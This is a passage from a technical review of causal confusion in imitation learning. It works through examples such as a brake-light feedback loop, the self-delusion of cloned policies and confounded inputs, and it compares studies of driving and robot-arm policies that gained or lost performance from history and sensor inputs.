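Spencer and colleagues' argument holds only if these two numbers are equal, as they are when the learner's inputs include everything the expert acts on. Here they can differ, because the past affects the action through the real pedestrian, whom the camera may have missed.

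With a million times as many recordings, the expert would be braking in about 95 million of 340 million such frames. The extra data would only measure 0.28 more precisely. A better camera does narrow the gap:

| Camera accuracy | Chance that the expert brakes if the light happens to be off | Chance if someone switched the light off |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 90% |
| 95% | 28% | 95% |
| 98.1% | 51% | 98.1% |
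| 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a perfect camera the two probabilities agree, and the light adds nothing. At 98.1% they are still far apart, but both are above one half, so a policy that takes the more probable action brakes either way. No amount of data removes the error, but it affects the driving only when it changes which action the policy takes.

### Taking one's own action for the expert's

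Earlier camera reports are useful when the clone is driving but not when the expert is. Suppose the camera has reported a pedestrian for ten frames in a row and the light has stayed dark. If the expert is driving, the dark light means that nobody was there one frame ago, because the expert sees perfectly and would have braked for a pedestrian. The earlier reports are therefore irrelevant, and the chance of braking is still 28%. But if the clone is driving, the light is dark only because the clone didn't brake, and two reports in a row are enough to make it 99.6% likely that somebody is there.

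*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion. A model that learned from an informed expert treats its own past actions as evidence of what the expert knew. The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then conditions on that choice and predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice always matched the prize. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, it predicts a prize with probability one half, which is correct.

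The recordings alone don't show which calculation is right. In a different game, somebody might put the prize into whichever box the player has opened. Recordings of that game would look identical, but the player's choice would determine where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues use a reversal like this to show that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal order.

Recordings also can't supply the missing training signal. Suppose the learner opens box 1 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 2. The recording doesn't show what the expert would do after finding the frog in box 1. Continuing with another recording in which the expert opened box 1 wouldn't help, because the prize was in box 1 in that game. Ortega and colleagues argue that this difficulty would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and observations, and describe learning such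 a policy from recordings alone as an open problem.

Their remedy requires an expert who is present during training. The learner acts, the expert then shows what the right action would have been, and training compares the learner's prediction with it. They note that this resembles DAgger but justify it differently. DAgger helps little if the learner can predict the expert's actions exactly, but if a hidden variable influences the expert, cloning stays biased "no matter how expressive the agent model is and how much data is available".

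DAgger fixes the clone in the pedestrian example in two rounds. The first clone follows the light, so if its drive starts with the light off, the light stays off whether or not anybody is in the road. On the frames with a reported pedestrian, the expert's label is "brake" 95% of the time, which is the interventional probability. Suppose the engineers add 10,000 frames from this drive, about half of them with a reported pedestrian, to the original 10,000. For a reported pedestrian with the light off, the combined data then has 4,845 labels for braking and 495 against, so the next policy starts braking when it should. But it doesn't stop once it has started, because the first drive included no frames with the light on. A second round of driving and labeling fixes that.

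### Five arms and two posteriors

Gambling machines with several levers, or arms, are a standard test of learning under uncertainty. Ortega and colleagues proposed a version for imitation, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran it at many noise levels in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In each episode, one of five arms is correct. The expert knows which one and pulls it with probability $1-\epsilon_{exp}$, and otherwise pulls one of the other four at random. Each pull gives a positive signal if the arm is correct and a negative signal if it isn't, but the signal is reversed with probability $\epsilon_{obs}$. The learner sees only which arms the expert pulls and the resulting signals.

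A learner in this position needs a posterior, meaning the probability of each possible hidden fact $c$ given the history $h_t$ so far. Let $E_i(c)$ be the probability that an expert who knew $c$ would have taken the action at step $i$, and let $O_i(c)$ be the probability of the observation that followed that action if $c$ is true. Cloning, which is off-policy, corresponds to

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} E_i(c)\,O_i(c).$$

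The on-policy version treats past actions as interventions:

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} O_i(c).$$

The only difference is the factor $E_i(c)$, which belongs in the formula if the expert took the actions. If the learner took them, including this factor treats each of the learner's guesses as evidence from the expert.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.8 and each wrong arm with probability 0.05. In the off-policy formula, each pull then multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is correct, rather than any particular other arm, by 16. If 10% of signals are reversed, a negative signal divides those odds by 9. A pull followed by a negative signal therefore multiplies the odds by 16/9, making the off-policy learner more confident in that arm. If only 5% of signals are reversed, the negative signal divides the odds by 19, and the learner becomes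 less confident. The on-policy learner becomes less confident after a negative signal as long as fewer than half the signals are reversed.

Swamy and colleagues ran 100 trials at each setting and checked whether the learner still made more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 steps. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every setting except the one where half the signals are reversed, which leaves them with no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, with sharp transitions between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random on the first step and kept repeating it however much negative feedback it received, so it was right in one episode out of five.

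The calculation with 10% and 5% helps explain why a slight change in noise can reverse the outcome. A small push toward or away from the wrong arm adds up over thousands of pulls. The off-policy learner is also safer when the expert errs more often. If the expert is right only half the time, a pull multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 16, and a negative signal easily outweighs it. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern and connect it to density ratios, since an erratic expert's runs look more like those of a learner that makes mistakes.

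These learners computed their posteriors from the expert's true policy and the true noise levels, instead of training a neural network on a limited number of recordings, so the failure can't come from too little data or an inflexible model.

### History in two simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues also ran tests on HalfCheetah and Ant, giving the robot a target speed that changed from run to run. The expert knew the target. In HalfCheetah, the learner saw only whether it was running above or below the target speed. In Ant, it did not see the target until step 200. They trained policies by cloning and by DAgger, using either the current observation alone or the last five steps of history.

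History lowered the cloned policies' average reward in both tasks. It didn't cause a sharp drop for DAgger, and by the end of a run DAgger predicted the expert's actions more accurately with history than without it. The evidence that history raised DAgger's reward is weaker, and each result averages only four training runs.

The accompanying theorem explains why early mistakes matter so much. It assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run, that history eventually reveals it, and that the expert could recover from any early mistake. Under these assumptions, an on-policy learner can match the expert's average reward over a long enough run. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including those made before the learner had any useful information, and Swamy and colleagues prove that cloning does as badly as this bound allows on some problems. Driving meets the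 assumptions only in part. A slippery road may stay slippery for the whole trip, but pedestrians come and go, and even an expert driver cannot undo hitting one.

### An input with two hidden causes

The light misleads a cloned policy because the policy controls it. An input that the policy doesn't affect can also do harm if two things the learner can't see both affect it.

Suppose an expert driver brakes exactly when the tail light of the car ahead is on. A driver in the left lane brakes if that tail light is on or the road is wet. The tail light is on half the time and the road is wet half the time, independently of each other. The learner can see the car in the left lane, but not the tail light or whether the road is wet.

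The left car brakes in three quarters of the frames. The expert brakes in two thirds of those frames and in none of the others. A clone that reproduces these frequencies exactly will brake half the time, as the expert does. But the left car always brakes on a wet road, so the clone brakes in two thirds of the wet frames and one third of the dry ones. The expert brakes in half of each. If braking on a wet road causes a skid, the expert skids in a quarter of all frames and the clone in a third. A clone that ignored the left car and braked at random half the time would also skid in a quarter.

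Watching the left car also raises the accuracy of the best guess about the expert's action from 50% to 75%. So an extra input has again improved prediction and worsened the outcome, this time with no feedback and no change in how often the learner sees each input.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first published in 2020) gives a rule for choosing inputs in such cases. It requires a causal diagram that includes the hidden variables and the reward. The engineer deletes every arrow that leaves the action, then looks for a set of inputs that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. Including a common cause as an input blocks the path that runs through it, but including a common effect opens a path that was blocked.

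If such a set $Z$ exists, a policy that copies $P(\text{action} \mid Z)$ earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every model that fits the diagram. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee a match, although the probabilities in the data sometimes make a match possible. When the learner sees everything the expert acts on, the full set of those inputs always qualifies as $Z$, a result Spencer and colleagues cite in their favor.

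In their driving example, drones film a highway from above. The drones record positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car ahead, which the human driver watches. With made-up numbers, the expert always earns a reward of 1, and a clone that perfectly reproduces the driver's observed behavior earns 0.5. No other policy limited to the drones' view would do better with those numbers, so the clone fails because it lacks information, not because it misuses an input.

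Their experiment is based on real highway recordings and includes the left car. As in the example above, the left car's braking depends on the hidden tail light and on hidden weather, and the weather also affects the reward. The policy that used only the front car's speed matched the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.0018. When the policy also used the left car's braking, the difference was 0.2937.

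This experiment demonstrates the effect, but its diagram makes two unusual assumptions. The first is that the tail light affects the reward only through the driver's action, which implies that hitting the car ahead carries no penalty. The second is that the driver ignores the weather even though it affects the reward. If either assumption fails, a hidden variable affects both the action and the reward, and no set of inputs qualifies. Failing to match the expert also doesn't necessarily mean driving worse. If braking on wet roads were beneficial, a clone that watched the left car would outperform the expert.

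The rule also doesn't rank sets of observations that fail it. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian affects both the expert's braking and whether anybody gets hurt, so neither the camera alone nor the camera with the light satisfies the rule. Yet one policy errs on 5% of frames and the other on 50%.

### Compasses and faulty sensors

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* applies the same kind of rule to much longer tasks. In one, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and the expert knows which way the robot is facing. The learner instead has a compass that responds to both this heading and a hidden wind, which also pushes the robot. The compass reading is a common effect of the heading and the wind, so the rule excludes it.

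Applying the rule exactly is impractical over a thousand steps, because the diagram has thousands of points and the list of inputs grows at every step. The paper instead solves the problem for a short window and slides the window along. It proves that this works if no influence reaches back further than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step. Someone still has to supply the correct diagram. Because the heading is hidden, the maze also doesn't strictly satisfy the rule for an exact match, so the resulting policy is approximate.

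The paper reports these rates of reaching the goal:

| Task | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, selected inputs | Best method with selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

In the humanoid tasks, hidden tremors replace the wind and a vibration sensor replaces the compass. The differences in the last row are within the margin of error, while those in the ant mazes are very large.

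However, the tests changed the wind as well as the driver. During training, with the same wind as in the expert's recordings, three methods that practise in the simulator scored about the same with and without the compass, and sometimes higher with it. The collapse came only when the researchers changed the wind's behavior. These results show what happens when a sensor's meaning changes, as in the 2022 test that replaced the previous action with noise, but not that a common effect causes much harm under stable conditions.

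In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) study an expert who acts partly on something the learner can only measure with error, such as how slippery the road is. They write that while conditions stay the same, using the measurements is usually better than discarding them. But if the sensors or the roads change between training and use, cloning can learn the wrong policy, and more demonstrations don't correct it. Leaving out the measurements doesn't reliably help either.

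They propose a different target, which is the action the expert would take most often in each observed state if somebody set that state from outside. A change in the sensor alone doesn't affect this target. However, the target averages over the hidden condition, so a driver who follows it brakes as the expert would on the most common kind of road, even when the wheels are already slipping on ice.

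Bo and Ghassami focus on external changes, but in the pedestrian example, putting the clone in control is enough to change what the light means. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* separates two kinds of hidden variable that these papers sometimes mix: things the expert sees but the learner doesn't, like the pedestrian, and noise that neither sees, like a gust that disturbs both the controls and the vehicle.

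### Making the expert see less

Autonomous driving researchers often create this mismatch on purpose. They can write an expert program that reads the exact position and speed of every vehicle from a simulator, then train a camera-based policy to copy it. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the expert's extra knowledge makes it a worse teacher.

The researchers started with an existing expert program in the CARLA simulator. It braked for pedestrians hidden from the student's cameras, and it crossed junctions with small safety margins around other cars because it had their exact speeds. The researchers changed it to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the student's view, taking weather and darkness into account. They also made it more cautious, so it now brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming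 cars when it turns across their path.

They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations:

| Expert that produced the data | Student, 2 km routes | Student, 150 m routes | Expert's own score, 2 km routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 | 73 |
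| Restricted view | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 | 73 |

The student's score on long routes rose by half, although the new expert drove no better than the old one. The gain on short routes was small. Each figure is an average over three trained students.

This is good evidence that differences between what the expert and student can see limit cloning in practice, but weaker evidence about confounding, because the researchers changed several things at once. A cautious expert may be easier to copy even if it uses no hidden information. The old expert's reactions to pedestrians the student couldn't see may also have added noise to the training data without making the student rely on a misleading input.

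The study also examined an input that misled the student. The expert follows a detailed route, while the student receives only a target point ahead. Nguyen and colleagues found that the student steered straight for this point, even when a vehicle or an obstacle was in the way. When they changed the network to combine the target point with the camera's view earlier, the long-route score rose from 34.05 to 40.70. They then gave the student the previous and following target points as well, which raised the short-route score from 87.26 to 89.29. On long routes, the increase was within the spread between students. The extra points helped because they gave the student more information about the expert's route.

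The student's reliance on the target point also helped the car return to its route after drifting off, and route deviations increased when the researchers weakened that reliance. Their best student, with more data and more sensors, scored 62 on the long routes, compared with the expert's 73. They attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and to the student's inability to recover after leaving the route. The study covers only hand-written experts in simulation, and human drivers can't simply limit what they notice.

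### What is left of the covariate-shift account

Under covariate shift, the correct action for each input stays the same. Spencer and colleagues' account fits the dashboard example because braking is correct when a pedestrian is visible and the lamp is off, whether the expert or the learner is driving.

The condition fails with the imperfect camera because the right response to an input changes along with the input's frequency. When the light is off and the camera reports a pedestrian, the better choice on the expert's drives is not to brake, since the expert is braking in only 28% of those frames. On a drive where the clone has kept the light off, the better choice for the same inputs is to brake, because a pedestrian is there 95% of the time.

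We can again describe the problem as covariate shift if we count the real pedestrian as part of the situation, as the earlier density-ratio calculation did. But the learner can't train on a variable it doesn't have. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* makes a similar point about methods designed to withstand covariate shift. These methods change which situations count most in training but keep the relation between the learner's inputs and the expert's action as it was in the recordings.

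Choudhury and Bagnell co-wrote both the 2021 paper that called causal confusion a form of covariate shift and the 2022 paper with the five arms. The later paper treats the learner's past actions as interventions and the hidden context as a confounder, but still describes the result as covariate shift. It classes the 2019 work as a study of shift, not of missing information. On that reading, Spencer and colleagues were right to call causal confusion covariate shift in the benchmark tasks where the learner sees what the expert acts on, but causal language is necessary when the learner can't see it.

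## How often it happens outside constructed tests

The dashboard lamp is a hypothetical example, and in the benchmark tests the researchers added the misleading input themselves. How much engineers should worry depends on how often the failure appears in systems that weren't built to produce it. Neither side of the dispute has counted how often this happens, though both have commented on it.

### The two positions

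De Haan and colleagues write that causal misidentification is common in natural settings, and that the evidence suggests it is "pervasive" in real-world imitation learning. But they tested their method for finding the causes of the expert's actions only in "somewhat simpler synthetic settings" meant to mimic the natural ones.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" argues that real problems don't come with a clean list of inputs to fall back on. In MountainCar, a researcher can delete the extra number and recover the original task. An engineer who mounts a camera in a car gets the dashboard along with the road, and may not know which parts of the picture could mislead a policy. As evidence that this happens in practice, the paper cites three driving studies in which a record of the past made cloned policies worse, and a fourth on speed. It acknowledges that none of the three studies of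 history attributed the result to causal misidentification.

Spencer and colleagues agree that these failures happen but dispute the explanation. They list much the same driving studies, say latching is often observed in them, and attribute it to feedback. Four of the five authors worked at Aurora Innovation, a self-driving company, so they probably knew the problem first-hand, but the paper gives no figures from the company's cars.

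They also doubt that standard benchmarks can be used to learn anything about real driving. They call these benchmarks "too easy", because plain cloning did nearly as well as the expert when they re-ran them. They ask for tests in which the learner cannot reproduce the expert exactly but the expert's recordings still cover the situations the learner will reach. Such tests would measure how often the clone disagrees with the expert in the situations the clone itself reaches. They would detect the failure whatever it is called, but they would still be constructed tests.

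All three NeurIPS reviewers of the 2019 paper by de Haan and colleagues recommended acceptance, according to the conference's summary. The reviewer who had asked whether the trouble comes mostly from people adding previous actions to the input also asked whether the lesson was simply not to do that. After reading the reply, this reviewer raised the paper's score and called it an important paper. But none of the reviewers named a real system that had failed this way, so their reviews are stronger evidence that the idea is important than that the problem is common.

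Engineers can't always avoid the problem by leaving out previous actions, because other inputs, such as the trail of past positions in the Grand Theft Auto experiment, can reveal the same information.

### What a convincing case needs

A policy that drives worse after an engineer adds an input may do so for several reasons, and different evidence excludes each of them.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it excludes |
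|---|---|
| Two policies with the same data and network, one with the input and one without | A different expert, dataset or design |
| Held-out loss no worse with the input, closed-loop performance worse | Overfitting, or a network too small to handle the extra input |
| The policy's own actions change the input | A sensor that changed for some other reason |
| Editing that input alone changes the policy's behavior | A failure that comes from some other input |
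| Several trained copies and enough trials | Chance |

The requirement about held-out loss matters because a network predicts the expert badly on new frames if it has memorized its training frames or been overloaded by the extra input. If prediction stays as good or improves while driving gets worse, neither explanation is enough. Training a larger network for longer is a useful further check, because Spencer and colleagues would expect the harm to shrink if the policy class was the problem.

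A case needs at least one of the two kinds of evidence about the input itself. Editing the input shows that the policy relies on it, but not why it became misleading in use. If the policy's own actions change the input, feedback is a possible reason, though the policy may not rely on the input.

The example with the imperfect camera and the light would pass both. Flipping the light changes the policy's action every time, while flipping the camera's report never does. An engineer could also let the policy drive while the light shows the action the expert would have taken in the previous frame. The error would fall from 50% of frames to 2%, which would show that feedback through the light causes the failure. This requires an expert who can watch the policy drive.

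Editing an input can also mislead, because setting one input to an unusual value may create a combination absent from the network's training data, and the resulting output may be a poor guide to its normal behavior. Edits that return an input to a familiar value give more reliable evidence.

Robot trials are slow, so researchers often run few of them and can easily underestimate the role of chance. Suppose one policy succeeds in 21 of 30 trials and another in 18. The gap is ten percentage points, with a standard error of about twelve. If the true success rates were 70% and 60%, researchers would need about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the trials would compare two particular networks, and another training run might reverse which policy does better.

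These strict requirements can exclude real cases. For example, an extra input might mislead a policy and also make learning harder. The held-out loss would then get worse, and the two effects would be hard to separate. The number of cases that meet the requirements is therefore a lower bound on how often the problem occurs.

### Past motion and speed in driving

The Grand Theft Auto study by Wang, Devin and colleagues comes closest to meeting the criteria. Adding history improved the policy's predictions but worsened its driving, and the past positions in that history came from the car's own driving. However, the study did not test the effect of changing those positions.

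The other two history cases are Muller and colleagues' 2006 study of off-road driving and *ChauffeurNet*, a 2018 driving paper by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale. According to Spencer and colleagues, Muller's team noticed the correlation between past and present actions in steering, and Bansal's team noticed it in braking. De Haan and colleagues say that more information led to worse results in both studies, but the only driving figures they reprint are from Grand Theft Auto. This evidence is enough to count both studies as reports of the symptom, but not to rule out the rival explanations.

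The inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues described fits the feedback account well, because a policy that doesn't accelerate from a stop keeps its own speed reading at zero. But the expert also uses speed, so comparing policies with and without the reading wouldn't separate the harm from the loss of useful information.

### A robot arm and a raised table

The clearest example of removing a single input comes from robotics. Robot policies usually receive camera images and the proprioceptive state, which is the robot's own reading of its joint angles or gripper position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with and without this reading.

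In the main example, a robot picks up a pen and puts it in a pen holder. People controlled the robot remotely to record 300 demonstrations, all with the table 80 cm high. The researchers then fine-tuned π0, a large pre-trained robot policy, and tested it 30 times at each of three table heights. The policies had an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and they output movements relative to the gripper's current position.

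| Use of the state reading | 80 cm, as in training | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Included, but shifted to match the table height | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Left out | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |

In the second row, the researchers kept the network and table from the first row and changed only the height reading, moving it back toward the values seen in training. Success rose from zero to 100%. This is strong evidence that the policy failed because it relied on its height reading.

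A difference of 0 against 30 is too large to plausibly be luck, and the same pattern appeared in two other types of policy. With a pair of wide-angle wrist cameras, both failed every trial at the new heights when they had the state reading, but succeeded in 93% and 87% of trials without it.

The person controlling the robot was presumably guiding the gripper toward the pen, and the gripper's absolute height predicted the right movement only because the table never moved. If so, the height is a nuisance variable, and the case fits the definition of causal misidentification. But the case differs from the brake lamp, because the policy's own movements changed the height reading in every trial at 80 cm and the policy still succeeded in all of them. The reading became misleading only after somebody moved the table. The windshield wipers are a better comparison, since they mislead a policy only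 when an outside event breaks their link with rain.

The reading also helped when it was right, at least with a single ordinary wrist camera. At 90 cm, the policy with the shifted reading succeeded in all 30 trials, compared with 17 for the policy with no reading. With the pair of wide-angle cameras, the policy without the reading succeeded in 29 of 30.

More varied demonstrations helped little. The researchers collected 30 demonstrations at each centimetre from 75 to 84 cm, and the resulting policy still succeeded in only about 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights lie outside that range, so the result doesn't show whether demonstrations at heights above and below each of them would have helped.

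When nothing was moved, policies with and without the state reading performed about equally well. Across five real tasks, including folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, the reading changed the success rate by at most about three percentage points, in either direction. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, the average success rate was 93.8% with the reading and 94.5% without it. The real trials could have missed a small difference, because a policy with a true success rate of 90% would score 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time.

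In one result from the study, the state reading appears to do harm even without an outside change. When the researchers reduced the number of demonstrations from 300 toward 50, success on the original task fell for policies with the state reading and fell much less for policies without it. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They may be right, but they don't report held-out loss, which would help distinguish a policy that memorized particular movements from one that predicted new demonstrations well and still failed.

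### Longer memories for robots

Robotics researchers have argued about observation history for the same reason as driving researchers. A robot that receives only the current observation can't count the scoops it has already moved, but policies with longer memories have often performed worse. Recent studies differ on how often this happens and why.

Many of these policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions that fits the observation. A regression policy instead computes a single best guess for the next action. If people demonstrated a task in two different ways, a diffusion policy can produce either, while a regression policy may output something in between.

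Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured whether policies with history really copy their past actions. They recorded each policy at work and trained a small network to predict its current action from its previous action alone. They did the same with the human demonstrations and compared the two average squared errors:

$$\text{predictability ratio} = \frac{\text{error on the demonstrations}}{\text{error on the policy's own runs}}.$$

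A ratio above one means that the policy's actions depend more on its previous actions than the demonstrator's did, as expected of a policy that latches. Regression policies often had ratios above one. Diffusion policies had ratios far below one, with a dependence on past actions roughly ten to a hundred times weaker than in the demonstrations.

History clearly lowered the performance of diffusion policies, while regression policies showed no such drop. This is surprising because, if copying were the main danger, performance should have dropped most in the policies that copied most. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies have the opposite problem and fail to connect their future actions to their past ones.

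The ratio is a rough measure because it uses the raw squared error. A robot that gets stuck and barely moves will look highly predictable even if it never learned to copy its past actions, while one that fumbles after a failed grasp will look unpredictable. Part of the difference in ratios could therefore come from how each policy fails. Still, when the researchers added a training task that strengthened the link to past actions, both the ratio and the success rate rose, which would not be expected from latching.

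With that extra training, policies did better with history than without it. On four real tasks that require memory, such as replacing one mug with another, policies without history averaged 15% success, while policies with history and the extra training averaged 70%. Policies with history but no extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. In the simulated tasks, policies with the extra training outperformed those without history by over 30% on average. They outperformed policies with history but no extra training by 50% according to the paper's text, and by over 60% according to one of its captions.

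A larger study suggests that plain history is less harmful than this. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies on five simulated tasks, varying the length of history, the amount of data and the network design. Three of the tasks need only a short history: lifting an object, fitting a square part onto a peg, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. The other two require memory, because the robot has to move an object to the center of the table and later return it to the side where it started. The robot pushes the object in one of these tasks and grasps it in the other.

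For each task, the researchers chose a typical amount of data and also tried half and twice that amount. With half the data, longer histories hurt in three of the five tasks. They had no effect on lifting with any amount of data, and grasping and returning the object worked reasonably well even with the smallest dataset. With more data, longer histories did less harm, and for the square part the remaining drop with the largest dataset was not statistically significant.

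Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in the pushing task with little data, the long-history policies often couldn't push the block properly. When they did push it to the center and back, they usually returned it to the correct side, so they were using the distant past correctly but handling the block poorly. The researchers suspect overfitting, which then produces covariate shift when the policy runs.

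This doesn't quite rule out a misleading input. A policy that copies a recent movement could also push clumsily, and more data can fix causal misidentification when the learner sees everything the expert acts on. Held-out loss could help distinguish overfitting from a misleading input, because it should get worse with more history if the policies overfit. The paper's main comparison reports success rates, so it doesn't settle the question. Agarwal and colleagues say that causal confusion in diffusion policies still needs rigorous study.

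Network design mattered as much as data. A transformer, which is a common design, largely failed with long histories, while a network that looks up each past observation separately did much better. On the T-shaped block, the transformer's decline from short to long histories resembled the one Torne and colleagues had reported. Longer histories may therefore hurt one network and not another, even when the comparison within each network is fair.

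"Plain history" also differs between the two studies. All of the fixed-length policies that Agarwal and colleagues call "naive" learned to predict their past actions as well as their future ones, which is close to the extra training that Torne and colleagues introduced. The later study therefore shows that this training doesn't always prevent the harm, since some of these policies still got worse with little data. It doesn't show that history is harmless without the training. When Agarwal and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier method, they found that keeping the image-processing part of the network fixed after training it on short histories also contributed to the method's success.

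### Deleting one object at a time

Researchers can also edit the inputs of a trained driving system without training a second one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, a planner that learned by imitation. SparseDrive converts its camera images into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types, and then plans a path. If $Q$ is the full list and $e$ is the car's own state, the influence of object $i$ is the distance its removal moves the planned path:

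$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f(Q \text{ without } i,\; e)\rVert.$$

The researchers then scored each object on whether it could physically affect the car. The score depends on whether the object is or soon will be in the car's path, how soon the two might collide, what kind of object it is, and the system's confidence that it exists. They treat an object as a suspected misleading input if it changes the plan a lot but has a very low score.

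On nuScenes recordings, relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones, which is reassuring about the planner's general behavior. But the average can hide occasional cases where a roadside object changes the car's planned path. In some frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a relevant one did.

The physics score can also understate an object's relevance. A careful driver would slow down for a pedestrian standing still at the kerb, but the score is close to zero because the pedestrian is outside the car's path and isn't approaching it. Giving pedestrians more weight doesn't fix this. Guo and colleagues report good accuracy on artificial scenes in which they had fixed the status of every object, but a real driver's reasons are harder to know. Some of the influence they call spurious may be caution that the planner learned correctly.

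Suppressing the suspect objects changed the standard error metrics on recorded drives by less than 0.1 m. The researchers take this as proof that such metrics can't be used to detect a change in what the planner relies on. But the change would also be small if the suspect objects rarely mattered, and only closed-loop tests could show which explanation is right. Roadside objects also don't respond to the pedals, so any harm they cause would come from an unusual scene, not from the planner's own last action.

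*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as established, citing earlier studies for the claim that planners which rely on their own past motion do very well on recordings but degrade catastrophically when they drive. It also suggests that if other cars in the recordings brake mostly at intersections, a planner might learn to slow down at every intersection, including empty ones. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes show straight driving, according to the paper, which leaves few examples to correct such a habit. These are good reasons to look for misleading inputs that nobody planted, although the intersection shortcut is so far a plausible failure rather than an observed one.

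### How the reported cases compare

The table is based on each study's main results. Every row except the last compares policies trained with and without the input, or with more and less of it.

| Input | Held-out loss | Closed-loop performance | Evidence about the input itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past positions in Grand Theft Auto V | Better | Worse | The policy's driving changes it, but nobody edited it |
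| Arm position, table moved | Not reported | Much worse | Editing it restored success |
| Arm position, few demonstrations | Not reported | Worse | The arm's movements change it, but nobody edited it |
| Plain history in diffusion policies | Not in main results | Worse | Measured copying was weaker than the demonstrator's |
| Long history, half the usual data | Not in main results | Worse in three of five tasks | The policies used the distant past correctly |
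| Irrelevant objects in SparseDrive | Hardly changed without them | Not measured | Deleting them sometimes moved the plan |

Among the natural cases, only the Grand Theft Auto one combines a better held-out loss with worse driving, and only the arm with the moved table has an edit that repairs the failure. The missing result would not be difficult to add in either case. Wang, Devin and colleagues could have replaced the trail of past positions with one from a car that was driving correctly, and Zhao and colleagues could have reported how well each policy predicted demonstrations it hadn't trained on.

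Spencer and colleagues' description fits more of these rows than de Haan and colleagues' does. In every row with worse performance, the policy received inputs that were rare or absent in its training. Reliance on a specific wrong input is well established only for the arm's position, and there the change came from outside the policy. Knowing which input was at fault let the researchers restore full success in that case by correcting a single reading, without new demonstrations.

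### When more inputs help

Extra inputs also improved a policy in the robot arm study. Zhao and colleagues left out the state reading, varied the cameras, and tested the pen task with the table at new heights and with the pen holder shifted sideways by 5 or 10 cm.

| Cameras | Success at new heights | Success with the holder shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 22% | 13% |
| Overhead and one ordinary wrist camera | 87% | 27% |
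| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98% | 58% |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

Adding wrist cameras helped at every step. Adding the overhead camera to the two wide-angle wrist cameras hurt performance, and the harm became severe when the researchers made larger changes to the positions of the table and pen holder. With the table at 100 cm, the policy with the overhead camera failed every trial and the policy without it succeeded every time. With the pen holder 20 cm from its original place, the success rates were 0% with the overhead camera and 80% without it.

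How an input responds to the policy's actions can't explain the difference. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so the policy's own movements determine nearly everything it shows, whereas much of the fixed overhead camera's picture doesn't depend on the robot at all. When someone raises the table, the wrist camera can still show the pen from the usual angle once the arm has moved into position, but the overhead camera shows a scene unlike those in the policy's training data. This is ordinary covariate shift, and the experiment provides no evidence that the policy mistook an effect of its actions for a cause.

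In the tasks that require memory, history helped once there was enough data. A policy that can't tell where the block started can only guess where to return it. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a real task in which a robot scoops marshmallows into a bowl exactly twice and then presses a button. The bowl starts with an arbitrary number of marshmallows, so the robot can't tell how many scoops it has made by looking at the bowl. With 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 steps, their policy had a high success rate. Mark and colleagues had reported that plain history failed on a similar task, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the robots and surroundings differed.

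Some driving inputs have also helped. The student policies in *LEAD* completed short routes better when Nguyen and colleagues gave them the previous and following target points. Codevilla and colleagues' policies needed the speed reading to hold a desired speed, despite the inertia problem.

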